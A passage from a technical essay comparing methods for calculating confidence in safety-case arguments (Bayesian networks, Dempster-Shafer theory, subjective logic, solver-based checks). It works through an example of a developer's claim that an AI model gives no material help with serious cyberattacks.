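As the last two rows show, this method settles the dispute over whether a context element is a definition or a further claim by making the author choose one. Under the row for assumptions, the network in the cyberattack example would treat the assumption about partial help as certain. An assessor who is only 90% confident in it has to redraw it as a goal or lower the belief in the strategy's rule. Otherwise, the calculation will leave out that doubt.

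Many ordinary GSN diagrams need changes before the translation can begin. A goal cannot connect directly to another goal, because the network needs a strategy to supply the rule, and each strategy needs a justification. Wherever evidence directly supports a goal, the author must add at least one reference to a claim that removes a source of doubt about the evidence, such as a claim that the testers were competent or that the test software recorded failures correctly. GSN has no place for a rule between evidence and a goal, so the translator also adds a node for the unstated rule that evidence of this type establishes a claim of this type. For B in the cyberattack example, the rule would be roughly "a model that completes no tasks in such runs cannot complete them when properly prompted". The test logs are then fixed as true, and the doubt about repeated attempts applies to the rule.

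The final step is to fill in the tables. For a conclusion, Nešić and colleagues enter 1 in the row where the rule is sound and all premises are true, and 0 in every other row. They object to earlier networks that asked experts for the probability of a conclusion when a premise is false, because such numbers are hard or impossible to estimate and can leave belief in the conclusion high after a crucial premise has failed. Entering 0 avoids the question and turns the result into a lower limit:

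belief in conclusion ≥ match × belief in rule × belief₁ × … × beliefₙ

Beliefs 1 to n are those in the premises. "Match" is the probability that the conclusion follows when the rule is sound and the premises are true. It is 1 when the premises have exactly the form the rule requires. If the rule requires evidence that H2 is rarer than the limit, but the evidence is missing or shows that H2 is more common, the assessor sets the match close to 0.

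Belief in a rule is 1 if someone has proved that it follows from the axioms. It may also be 1 if a standard prescribes the rule and the safety case argues for compliance with that standard, though compliance does not guarantee safety. For rules that link evidence to claims, the assessor can consult studies of how many faults testing, review and program analysis find. In other cases, someone has to choose a number for the degree of belief.

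The formula also assumes that the premises are independent, given the evidence. Nešić and colleagues defend this by noting that safety standards and the formal definitions of safety-case notations either forbid dependence between premises or never use it. But how people write safety cases is little evidence that the doubts are in fact independent. The formula's "lower limit" holds only when the independence assumption is acceptable. For A, B and C, it gives 0.612 if the rule is certain, but the true confidence in T can be as low as 0.55 if the three doubts never overlap.

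### Where earlier methods gave implausible values

Nešić and colleagues tested their method on a small safety case with two hazards, applying changes that the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway had used to criticise earlier methods. They set belief in the rules for review, testing and formal verification at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and belief in each of four claims about tools and staff at 0.99. The network's tables for the conclusions contain only ones and zeros, so its result is the product of these seven numbers, about 0.81. The team chose the values partly to get a result close to the earlier methods' figure of about 0.8.

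| Version of the safety case | Belief in the top-level claim |
|---|---|
| 2 hazards, all evidence present | 0.81 |
| 20 hazards, all evidence present | 0.56 |
| 20 hazards, one item of evidence missing | 0.057 |
| 20 hazards, one item contradicting its claim | 0.057 |
| 2 hazards, one item missing | 0.08 |
| 20 hazards, little belief that the hazard list is complete | 0.063 |
| 20 hazards, mostly very strong evidence for the added ones | 0.60 |
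| 20 hazards, mostly strong evidence for the added ones | 0.19 |

In several earlier methods, the top-level belief fell by only a few per cent when one of twenty hazards lacked evidence or had evidence against its mitigation, because the other nineteen were well supported and outweighed it. Nešić and colleagues regard this as plainly wrong, since the case defines a safe system as one in which every hazard is adequately mitigated. In some earlier methods, the top-level belief also hardly changed when belief that the hazard list was complete collapsed. In others, the effect of one missing item differed greatly depending on whether the case had two hazards or twenty.

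The last two rows cover cases where evidence is imperfect but not missing. Four of the eighteen added hazards have perfect evidence in both versions. Of the other fourteen, thirteen have a belief of 0.99 and one has 0.9 in the better version, while one has 0.99 and thirteen have 0.9 in the worse version. One earlier method gave similar, very low results for both versions, and these results hardly differed from those for the cases with missing or contrary evidence.

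The new method passes these tests because it multiplies its factors, so replacing any factor near 1 with 0.1 cuts the result to about a tenth. Bloomfield and Rushby dropped the product as a general formula partly because it falls so steeply as claims are added. In the new method, even with all the evidence in place, the result falls from 0.81 to 0.56 when the case covers eighteen more hazards. Nešić and colleagues consider that fall realistic, because twenty imperfectly mitigated hazards leave more room for error than two. Both positions are defensible, but a regulator could not apply the same threshold to small and large cases. Nešić and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the threshold should vary with the company, the complexity of the system and the stage of development. They add that one might calibrate it on a system already known to be safe, but leave how to do this to future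 work.

Their tests also check only the direction and rough size of changes, on one small argument. A method can respond correctly to missing evidence and still give 0.81 when the correct value is 0.6 or 0.95.

### Dependence that the diagram leaves out

An earlier proposal, *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* by Denney, Pai and Habli, combines the claims by averaging. Its example is part of the safety case for an experimental drone at NASA's Ames Research Center. The claim is that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. This depends on an air-speed probe, the specification of the calculation and a proof that the program follows the specification.

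Each node in their network has five states, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, and each state covers a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. For a node at the edge of the network, the assessor chooses a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1. The distribution for the probe's calibration centres on 0.9 because the wind-tunnel experiment had a 90% confidence level. A node further in gets a similar distribution, centred on the weighted average of the nodes that point to it. For instance, confidence that the computation is correct centres on the plain average of confidence in the specification and in the proof.

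With 0.9 for the proof and 0.1 for the specification, that average is 0.5. This is far too high, because a program that faithfully implements a wrong formula still gives wrong answers. Nešić and colleagues similarly object that the method reacts too weakly when confidence in a critical claim collapses, and that it does not define when or how an assessor should change the weights. Denney and colleagues themselves say that the weights, the independence assumptions and the dependence between lines of argument need justification.

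Bloomfield and Rushby describe this translation as automated, although Denney and colleagues call it only "potentially automatable" and give no procedure for it. A GSN or CAE diagram shows which claims support which, but not which subclaims might fail for the same reason. A program that uses only the diagram can therefore add an arrow from each subclaim to the claim above it, but cannot link subclaims that share a cause of failure. Someone who understands the system has to add those links. In the cyberattack example, no translation rule would have produced W.

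Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the automatic network has the complexity of a Bayesian network without its main benefit. This is less true of the procedure by Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, which can use a single node for a rule or claim that several parts of the argument share, so the calculation counts doubt about it only once. Whoever writes the argument still has to recognise that the parts share the rule or claim and record this.

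Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use project records to try to find some of the missing links. Their work began when someone discovered, after a safety case was finished, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, across many branches of the argument. They attach details to each item of evidence, including who produced it, who approved it and when, and which equipment was involved. A program then searches for shared sources of doubt and recalculates confidence in the top-level claim.

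Hobbs and colleagues tried this on a safety case for a train-control system with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. The program found that a reviewer had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after it was submitted. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and casting doubt on her approvals cut confidence in the top-level claim by 67.68%. The search finds only the kinds of link that someone has decided to record, and Hobbs and colleagues concede that the list of possible kinds could be endless, since even a supplier of components for the test equipment might introduce a common fault. They treat the confidence figures as starting points for comparison rather than accurate values.

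Their calculation also shows a way to fill large tables without asking for a number in every row. In a "noisy-OR", each piece of evidence has a confidence and a strength, meaning how well it would support the claim by itself:

confidence in claim = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − confidence₁ × strength₁) × … × (1 − confidenceₙ × strengthₙ)

Here k is the confidence in the claim without any of this evidence. In one of their examples, engineers are 90% confident in the test results for an algorithm, but the tests have a strength of only 17% because they cover few of the possible inputs. The engineers also have a proof with a strength of 100%, but nobody has checked it and confidence in it is 50%. With k at 0, confidence in the claim is about 0.58. Raising confidence in the proof to 90% would give 0.92, while raising confidence in the test results to 100% would give less than 0.59, so the engineers should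 check the proof. The formula requires the pieces of evidence to act independently, and any dependence between them would need its own node.

### Testing against a specification that may be wrong

Assurance by testing has dependencies of this type. Testers need an oracle, a way of telling whether each output is correct. They derive it from the same specification that programmers use to write the program, so an error in the specification can produce both a faulty program and an oracle that accepts it. An argument diagram may still show "the specification is correct" and "the oracle is correct" as unconnected subclaims.

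Bloomfield and Rushby adapt a network by Littlewood and Wright to this problem. Arrows run from the specification to the program and the oracle, and from those two to the test result. The arrow runs from the program to the result because the program's quality affects whether it passes, even though the result supports the claim that the program is correct. Analysts can then use the network to infer the program's quality from the result. Another node records whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it is correct.

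The inputs are as follows:

- The specification is correct with probability 0.99.
- The program is correct with probability 0.99 if the specification is correct and 0.5 if it is not.
- Confidence that the specification is testable is high with probability 0.95 if the specification is correct and 0.2 if it is not.
- If the specification is correct, the oracle is correct with probability 0.99 when testability is high and 0.70 when it is low. If the specification is wrong, the figures are 0.02 and 0.01.
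- A correct program always passes with a correct oracle, and passes half the time with a bad one.
- An incorrect program passes with probability 0.05 with a correct oracle and 0.30 with a bad one.

According to the published results, an incorrect program passes the tests with probability 33.07%. This falls to 13.33% if the developer tests only when testability is high. Requiring high testability works because about a third of incorrect programs come from an incorrect specification, and those nearly always have a bad oracle as well. Among incorrect programs with a highly testable specification, only about a tenth come from an incorrect specification.

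| Probability | Testability not required | High testability required |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect program passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| A correct program passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| A program that passed is correct | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| A program that failed is correct | 59.21% | 36.33% |

In the last row, a program that fails its tests without the testability requirement is still more likely to be correct than not. This is because the probability of a correct program was already 98.5% before testing, and a bad oracle fails half of the correct programs.

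The published figures for incorrect programs do not follow from the published inputs. Without the requirement, an incorrect program has a correct oracle with probability 0.652 and a bad one with probability 0.348, so it should pass with probability 0.652 × 0.05 + 0.348 × 0.30, or 13.70%. With the requirement, the figure should be 7.58%. All the published results follow if an incorrect program with a bad oracle passes about 86% of the time instead of 30%, so the tables in the software probably differed from those in print. With the printed inputs, the requirement still helps, but it prevents about 6 acceptances per 100 incorrect programs rather than 20.

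Bloomfield and Rushby call the inputs "plucked from the air" and do not consider them realistic. They value the exercise because filling in the tables makes people think about how the subclaims depend on each other, and because changing one value at a time can show which evidence would help most.

### When a second line of evidence lowers confidence

Engineers often support a claim in two ways, for example by testing a program and by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Littlewood and Wright modelled this combination with a Bayesian network in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims for software-based systems* (2007). A second line of evidence usually raises confidence in the claim, but under some assumptions it can lower confidence, even when it is favourable and would support the claim by itself.

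In an invented example with 1,000 equally likely worlds, the program is safe in 800. In 150 it is unsafe and violates a good specification. In the other 50 it is unsafe because the specification omits a danger, so the program can meet the specification and still cause harm.

| Type of world | Number | Tests pass | Proof succeeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program is safe | 800 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
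| Program violates a good specification | 150 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification omits the danger | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |

Confidence in safety starts at 0.8. After the tests pass, 865 worlds remain and the program is safe in 800 of them, which gives 0.925. Without any tests, a successful proof would raise confidence from 0.8 to 400 / 445, or about 0.90. But if the tests have already passed, the proof lowers confidence from 0.925 to 0.90.

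The proof succeeds in only half of the safe worlds, perhaps because the proof software often cannot finish on a complicated program. It succeeds in 90% of the worlds where the specification omits the danger, because a less demanding specification is easier to meet. The tests have ruled out most of the worlds where the program violates a good specification, so the main remaining risk is that the specification omits the danger. A successful proof makes such an omission more likely.

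If the proof succeeded in 95% of the safe worlds instead, having both would raise confidence to 0.94. Formulas that assume independent support, such as the product of doubts or the noisy-OR, cannot give the lower result, because they never let a favourable item reduce confidence. A reviewer given testing and proof as two lines of support could therefore ask how likely each would be to succeed if the specification were wrong.

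### Separating disbelief from ignorance

An ordinary probability does not show why someone is doubtful. An assessor whose confidence in B is 0.5 may have strong evidence on both sides or none at all. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, represents these two situations differently. The assessor distributes a total "mass" of 1 over the possibilities and may assign some of it to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them.

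Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, illustrate this with an indicator light. An observer assigns a mass of 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off". The 0.3 represents ignorance, since it supports neither answer. Belief in "on" is 0.2, the mass that supports it directly, and its plausibility is 0.5, which is one minus the belief in "off". An assessor with no evidence would assign the full mass of 1 to "on or off", so "on" would have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. An assessor with equally strong evidence on both sides would assign 0.5 to "on" and 0.5 to "off".

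Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying every mass from one by every mass from the other and assigning each product to the outcomes compatible with both. Suppose testing gives 0.5 to "the claim is true" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted, while a proof gives 0.75 to "true" and leaves 0.25 uncommitted. Only the product of the two uncommitted masses, 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, stays uncommitted, and the other 0.875 supports the claim. Guiochet and colleagues get the same 0.875 from their own formula for two independent lines of support. They assume that observed evidence cannot be false, so they set disbelief to zero for the items at the bottom of a safety case. As a result, their formula agrees with the product of doubts, and the distinction between disbelief and ignorance has no effect.

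The dispute over combination rules is about how to handle conflicting evidence. Suppose one assessor gives 0.99 to "true", another gives 0.99 to "false", and each leaves 0.01 uncommitted. Combining their assessments assigns 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the belief to a contradiction. Dempster's rule discards this share and scales the remaining 0.0199 up to 1, which gives about 0.497 to "true", 0.497 to "false" and 0.005 to ignorance. Ronald Yager's alternative rule moves the conflicting share to ignorance, which then has about 0.98. A reader would conclude from Dempster's result that the evidence is evenly balanced and leaves almost nothing unknown, but from Yager's that it is nearly useless.

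Many other rules exist, and methods for safety cases differ in which they use. Some methods use different rules for different types of argument. Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of rules as a sign that researchers have not settled how to apply the theory. Nešić and colleagues also chose ordinary probability, because Dempster-Shafer rules can give unrealistic results when they combine many beliefs. One later method reduces this problem by allowing at most two premises in each argument, but Nešić and colleagues doubt that this limit is practical for real safety cases.

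Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, represents an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. One can draw the opinion as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for complete belief, complete disbelief and complete uncertainty. In a common version, r favourable and s unfavourable observations give:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
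- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With 49 favourable and 49 unfavourable observations, belief and disbelief are 0.49 each and uncertainty is 0.02. An assessor who had to give a single probability might say 0.5 in both cases. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities that narrows as observations accumulate.

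Some methods for safety cases use Jøsang's triangle only to assess the evidence, then apply Dempster-Shafer rules to the rest of the argument. Others use subjective logic throughout. Bloomfield and Rushby find neither approach suitable for Assurance 2.0, in which the author answers objections before anyone calculates confidence, so little disbelief should remain.

Some ignorance can remain even after the developer has answered every objection. A confidence of 0.85 in B might come from ten attempts at the test tasks or from a thousand, and the single number does not show which. The linear program allows an assessor to enter a wide range for ten attempts and a narrow one for a thousand, which would preserve the difference without having to choose a combination rule.

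## What a reviewer can check in a model but not in prose

Suppose the developer in the cyberattack example sends an outside reviewer the written model. It contains the rule "A and B and C imply T", the confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and a list of the evidence under each claim. The developer also states a confidence of 0.95 in T, the claim that the AI model gives no material help with serious cyberattacks. The reviewer cannot run the AI model, read the test logs or talk to the staff, but can still check much of the argument, some of it with software.

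### Whether each step follows

To test a step, the reviewer looks for a situation in which its subclaims are true and its conclusion is false. The step from A, B and C to T passes, but only because the rule excludes that combination. The reviewer learns more by deleting the rule and searching again. The search then finds the case "A, B and C true, T false", and the reviewer has to work out what it would mean in practice. One possibility is an AI model that gives partial help, so the rule depends on the assumption that excludes this.

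A careful reader of the prose version could think of the same case, but in a long document they would first have to find the steps, and they might miss some. A written model lists all the steps, so a reviewer or a program can test each one.

When claims contain more detail than a single letter, software can find counterexamples that nobody had thought of. *Trusta*, by Chen, Deng and Du, describes a tool of the same name that attaches a formula to each claim and passes each step of the argument to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The tool uses the programming language Prolog for logical rules, the solver Z3 for arithmetic and the solver MONA for sets. In one example, the argument is that a system responds in under 2 seconds because processing takes less than 1 second and sending takes less than 0.5. If the limit for sending is 1.5 seconds instead,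 Z3 returns a counterexample in which processing takes 0.9 seconds and sending takes 1.4, for a total of 2.3 seconds.

The main Trusta example is a warehouse vehicle that has to stop before it hits an obstacle. It detects obstacles 3 metres away, starts braking within 0.1 seconds, travels at no more than 1 metre per second and slows by at least 0.18 metres per second every second. At top speed it travels up to 0.1 metres before braking starts and about 2.8 metres while braking, so it stops in time. Trusta still reported an error, with a counterexample in which the vehicle's speed was −2 metres per second, because the formula set a maximum speed but no minimum. Adding the condition that speed is greater than zero removed the error but did not make the vehicle any safer.

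Trusta also uses a language model to propose subclaims. Its proposals left out the danger of cargo sliding off during braking, because the top-level claim did not mention cargo. Users found this more serious omission and added the hazard, and a solver could then check the friction calculation. The solver would not have detected the missing hazard, since it tests only the claims it is given.

In the vehicle example, a language model translated 20 statements into formulas, and people also had to correct the logic or variable names in 12 of them. Chen and colleagues give no formula for the top-level claim that the vehicle can stop safely, and recommend a plain true-or-false value for claims this abstract. Trusta has the same limitation here as the letter T, because a solver can't test what "safely" means if the formula doesn't define it.

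Chen and colleagues report that the tool found overlooked problems in more than a dozen industrial cases, but they give details only for the vehicle. They also ran a study in which 60 safety experts, software developers and students rebuilt parts of existing arguments rather than reviewing them. They scored the results by how closely the wording matched the original. The same measure gave a very high score to a version of the vehicle argument with a reversed inequality, in which the cargo stays in place because the friction it needs is *greater* than the shelf can provide.

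*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* describes a related check that uses s(CASP), a logic-programming system. The system starts from the top-level claim and searches downwards for whatever would establish it. If the claim doesn't follow, the output shows where the derivation failed, so the author can correct the argument while still writing it.

A step can also pass only because its premises contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from premises that can never all be true. If one subclaim were that the AI model had internet access in every test and another were that no test computer had a network connection, the step would pass whatever T was. A reviewer should therefore check that the premises can all be true. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) includes an automatic check of this type for Lean, a language in which a computer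 can verify mathematical proofs. The check tries to prove a contradiction from a theorem's premises, and reports the theorem if it succeeds.

Computer-checked proofs can also serve as evidence at the bottom of a safety case. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) links claims to the theorem prover Isabelle and to two model checkers, which are programs that explore the possible states of a design. An engineer rewrites a requirement in a restricted form of English, which takes 5 to 10 minutes. Software translates it into a formal statement, and the result of the check goes into the safety case with a link to the requirement. Yan and colleagues tried this on four small robot designs. Where earlier researchers had written the formal statements by hand, the generated ones gave the same pass or fail results.

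One of the four designs is a robot that delivers mail, and its top-level claim is that it delivers the mail to its destination. The argument has three supporting claims:

- The probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each position away from the charger.
- The robot makes more than eight moves on average before it runs out.
- There is at least one path on which it does not get stuck.

One of the model checkers confirmed the first claim for all eight positions, with about 644,000 states each time. But all three claims could be true of a robot that often runs out of power before it delivers anything. A reviewer who tested the inference drawn from these claims would reject it, however reliable the proofs of the claims are. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that a safety case contains adequate claims.

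The terms in a proof may also be defined incorrectly. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which reports a proof in Lean, gives the example of a theorem about integer multiplication. If the software defines "multiplication" as some other operation, the proof is still correct but does not establish what readers think it does. In the cyberattack example, "material" and "serious" could also be defined differently from how readers understand them.

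### Coherent figures and supported figures

The reviewer compares the developer's 0.95 with the other three figures. Under the rule, confidence in T can be anywhere from 0.55 to 1, so 0.95 is coherent. For example, A, B, C and T might all be true in 55 of a hundred equally likely worlds. In the other 45, exactly one subclaim is false, and T might still be true in 40 of them. This matches all four of the developer's figures without breaking the rule.

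Coherence is a weak test, since figures of 0.56 and 0.999 for T would pass it too. The written argument *supports* a figure for T only if T is at least that probable under every distribution that the rule and the other figures allow. The highest figure it supports is 0.55, or 0.612 if the developer can show that A, B and C are independent, and both are well below 0.95.

The reviewer can also calculate what the developer must believe about the worlds where the argument fails. If p is the probability that A, B and C are all true, and the rule is certain, then:

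P(T, given that at least one subclaim is false) = (0.95 − p) / (1 − p)

This is 0.89 if p is 0.55, 0.87 if the claims are independent, and still 0.75 if the doubts overlap as much as possible, which makes p 0.8. The developer's numbers therefore imply that T would probably be true even if the tasks were badly chosen, the prompting was poor or the results did not carry over to deployment. The reviewer can ask why. If there is a good reason, such as experience with similar AI models that turned out to be harmless, the safety case should include it as a claim with its own evidence.

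Someone who read only the developer's paragraph might suspect overconfidence, but "we expect these results to hold" gives them no numbers to calculate with. If the prose stated all four numbers, a careful reader could do the same arithmetic, but they would still have to decide how the claims fit together, which the written rule specifies.

Nothing so far prevents the developer from claiming very high confidence in T, so the reviewer asks whether T could be true if C were false. Suppose the developer replies that C means the AI model will also fail the tasks in deployment, and agrees that a deployed model which completes them gives material help. This adds a second rule, "T requires C" (or "T implies C"). All the worlds in which T is true must now be among the 80 in which C is true, so confidence in T cannot exceed 0.8. The lower limit is still 0.55, but a confidence of 0.95 is now incoherent.

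The developer must now lower T to 0.8, raise C to 0.95, move both to a value in between, or withdraw the new rule. The reviewer has found a mistake without learning anything new about the AI model, but can't tell from the calculation which of the developer's statements is wrong.

The reviewer should get the developer's agreement before adding such a rule, because "T depends on C" is ambiguous. It may mean that T would be false without C, or only that the developer would have no good argument for T without C. In the second case, T could still be true for other reasons, and the limit of 0.8 would not apply. Anyone writing the rule has to choose between these meanings, whereas a reader of the prose may never notice that there are two.

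Contradictions can also arise between requirements that have no probabilities. *Weaving the Web of Assurance* (Karpati, Gao and Carte, 2026) proposes storing a safety case as a graph that links hazards, requirements, equipment, tests and evidence. When someone adds a set of requirements, software compares them with those already attached to the same part of the system. In the paper's example, a protection system sends data to outside diagnostic software over a link that must be one-way for security. The requirements for the diagnostic software include sending acknowledgements back, so the program rejects that part and keeps the rest. It can detect the conflict only because someone recorded the link's direction in a form that a program can compare.

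### Averages that hide the weakest claim

The developer might instead defend 0.95 by dividing serious cyberattacks into three types and assessing the claim "the AI model gives no material help" separately for each. The figures here are again invented.

| Type of attack | Weight | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Malicious software | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Attacks on industrial equipment | 0.1 | 0.50 |

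T covers serious cyberattacks of every type, so it is false if the AI model gives material help with any one of them. T therefore can't be true unless the claim about industrial equipment is true, and that claim has a probability of 0.5, the lowest of the three. This limits confidence in T to at most 0.5, even though the weighted average is 0.916, which is close to the stated confidence. If the three claims together are enough for T, the probability of T is at least 0.38, and it is 0.441 if the claims are independent.

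The average would suit a claim about whichever single type of attack occurs, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's partitioned case. A reviewer can tell which calculation is appropriate by asking whether the top-level claim would still hold if one hazard claim were false. If it would not, the average is wrong, whatever the weights. A reader of prose can ask the same question, but may not be able to tell from a phrase such as "high confidence across the main types of attack" that the developer took an average.

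*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao) proposes that developers attach machine-readable records of test results to data sets and AI models, and that software combine the records when developers combine the components. In one example, a chatbot's developers merge 8,000 documents that have a factual accuracy of 0.95 with 2,000 that have 0.80. The software gives the merged collection an accuracy of 0.92, the average weighted by number of documents. This is reasonable if accuracy means the share of documents that are correct, but it would be wrong as the probability that both collections meet some standard.

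For two AI models that vote on each answer, Zhao suggests using the lower of their scores as a conservative estimate for the pair. If one model withstands 80% of attacks and the other 60%, the estimate is 60%. But if a tied vote counts as a failure, the pair withstands an attack only when both models do. The Fréchet bounds for that are 40% and 60%, so the estimate is the best case rather than a conservative figure.

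### The reviewer's own inputs

The reviewer can also replace any of the developer's numbers that they consider too high. Suppose the comparison under C shows that customers will be able to connect the AI model to tools that were missing from the tests, and the reviewer lowers confidence in C from 0.8 to 0.5. The guaranteed minimum for T falls to 0.9 + 0.85 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.25. If the claims are independent, the value is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.3825.

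| Confidence in C | Guaranteed minimum for T | Minimum if independent | Maximum if T requires C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the reviewer) | 0.25 | 0.3825 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 (the developer) | 0.55 | 0.612 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.727 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.765 | 1 |

In prose, the reviewer could call the case for deployment weak, and the developer could reply that the other evidence is strong. With the written model, both can see how their disagreement about C affects T. The developer gives C a probability of 0.8 and the reviewer gives it 0.5. If they also accept that T requires C, those numbers are the highest confidence each can coherently have in T. Choosing between 0.8 and 0.5 for C requires examining the product and the tests, because the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

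Whether the disagreement matters also depends on how much confidence the decision requires. Suppose a board will release the AI model only if the argument supports a confidence of at least 0.9. The guaranteed minimum of 0.55 is too low, and removing the doubt about any one claim would not raise it enough. Certainty about C would raise the minimum only to 0.75, and certainty about B only to 0.70. The developer would have to remove all doubt about both to reach 0.9. The board can therefore refuse without settling the argument over C.

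With a threshold of 0.6, the argument passes at 0.612 if the claims are assumed to be independent and fails at 0.55 without that assumption. Even with it, lowering any one of the three confidences by 0.02 brings the result below 0.6. A reviewer with limited time should then concentrate on how the claims depend on each other, which the developer's paragraph doesn't mention. The threshold itself is a decision about acceptable risk, and nothing in the argument can justify it.

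Hobbs and colleagues use a formula, the "noisy-AND", that adds two further inputs a reviewer can vary:

confidence in parent = (1 − k) × [1 − (1 − confidence₁) × strength₁] × … × [1 − (1 − confidenceₙ) × strengthₙ]

The term k is the doubt about the parent claim that remains when all the subclaims are certain, and each strength measures how much the parent depends on that subclaim. With k at 0 and all strengths at 1, the formula again gives 0.612 for T. If the strength of C is 0.5, so that losing C would only halve confidence in T, the result rises to about 0.69. If k is instead 0.1, perhaps because of doubt about partial help, and all strengths are 1, it falls to about 0.55. A reviewer can therefore ask for the reasons behind k and the strengths as well as those behind the confidences. The formula assumes independence, so these results are not guaranteed minimums.

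### Evidence that several claims share

A reviewer who changes one number at a time can underestimate the effect of a problem that affects several claims. Suppose the evidence list shows that the test logs under B and the comparison under C both rely on the same logging software. If that software were faulty, the reviewer would lower both claims to 0.5. Lowering B alone reduces the guaranteed minimum for T from 0.55 to 0.20. Lowering both reduces it to zero, so the argument no longer guarantees any confidence in T.

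Readers of a prose safety case can find shared evidence by searching for the same report or name in different chapters. This is harder if the chapters refer to the evidence differently, or if two reports rely on the same equipment but don't mention it. Tree diagrams can also hide these connections. Karpati and colleagues point out that different safety requirements often involve the same component, but a tree has to repeat that component in several branches or leave out some of its links.

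The program that Hobbs and colleagues used on a train-control case searches for shared people and equipment, then recalculates confidence in the top-level claim. It also looks for documents that nobody approved and for people who approved many documents in a very short time. Doubting one reviewer's approvals removed about two thirds of the confidence in the top-level claim, partly because the program treated her work as a full review of the content. The record did not describe it as a confirmation review, which takes less time because it checks only whether people followed the correct process. The warning therefore justifies asking how she reviewed the reports, but it does not show that she reviewed them badly.

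The train-control case was realistic but artificial, and Hobbs and colleagues have yet to try the method on a real one. They found it tedious to enter the details by hand, although a company could take most of them from its existing records. They also warn that staff can easily defeat the check. Someone who doesn't intend to read a report can wait two days before approving it, and the program will not flag the approval. An outside reviewer must also rely on the developer for the names, times and equipment numbers used in the search.

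In a graph like the one Karpati and colleagues propose, a reviewer can also search for every hazard that no requirement addresses, every requirement without a mechanism to satisfy it, and every claim whose evidence is missing or out of date. In a document, someone has to compare lists by hand to find these gaps. The search covers only what someone has entered, so it would miss the hazard of cargo sliding off a vehicle if nobody had thought to list it. Karpati and colleagues leave it to human reviewers to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

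### What changed between versions

Suppose the developer answers the reviewer's objection with a second version that raises confidence in C from 0.8 to 0.95. All the figures are now coherent, even with the rule that T requires C, and the guaranteed minimum for T has risen from 0.55 to 0.70. If the evidence under C hasn't changed, the reviewer can ask what justified the higher confidence in C. In a prose version, the same revision might change "we expect these results to hold" to "we are confident that these results will hold". An ordinary document comparison tool would find the new words, but it wouldn't show how much of the confidence in T depends on them.

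The comparison has to include the definitions. The developer might change only the definition of a "serious" attack, raising the minimum damage from $1 million to $100 million. T would keep its wording and its 0.95, but it would no longer cover most of the attacks it covered before. A program that compared only the numbers would report no change. If the definition is a separate element linked to T, as in a GSN diagram, a program can report that T needs another review. The reviewer then has to judge whether the new definition is acceptable.

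Karpati and colleagues would use the links in their graph to find everything a change might affect. If an engineer replaces a component, a search lists the requirements, tests and evidence that depend on it, and people decide which still hold. When the design changes, Yan and colleagues' software can go further for the claims it checks, by regenerating the formal statements and rerunning the proofs.

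Zhao's proposal is for AI developers who release new versions every week or even every day. Each test record includes a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which in practice changes if anyone alters the file. If an AI model's hash differs from the one in the record, the old test result does not automatically apply to it. Software then rechecks only the parts of the safety case that depend on the changed file. An outside reviewer could compare hashes to detect whether a developer had tested one version of B's AI model and released another. A matching hash shows only that the file is the same, so a poor test of the right AI model would still pass this check.

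In Zhao's chatbot example, checks continue after release. The safety rules require a factual error rate below 3% and an automatic return to the previous version if the rate exceeds 4%. When the rate rises from 2% to 5%, the software alerts the engineers and restores the previous version. This is only one illustration, and its numbers are test results rather than anyone's confidence in a claim. A developer would still need to argue that a low error rate on sampled questions makes the chatbot safe.

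Karpati and colleagues call the graph method conceptual and experimental, and have so far applied it only to representative examples. They plan to convert public licence applications for nuclear plants into graphs and test whether reviewers then find problems faster or more reliably than by reading the documents. A language model will do much of the conversion, so a gap in the graph could mean that the application has a fault or that the language model missed a sentence.

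## Counterexamples to the confidence calculations

Most methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument came with a worked example whose result looked sensible. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested whether the results would still look sensible after small changes to the examples. They collected twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or something close to it, and one uses a weighted average. They argue that one plausible result is weak evidence for a method, since a user needs to know that it is right in most similar cases, but that one implausible result is enough to show that it can't be trusted in all cases.

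They first tried to reproduce each paper's own example, and succeeded for ten of the twelve methods. The papers on the other two had no worked example that they could replicate. They judged one of the ten examples unsuitable for altering. They altered the other nine, for instance by adding hazards or spoiling a piece of evidence, but kept the original weights and formulas so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the methods. All nine methods gave implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby overstate this finding when they write that "all" the methods failed, but the remaining three were not tested this way only because they lacked a suitable example.

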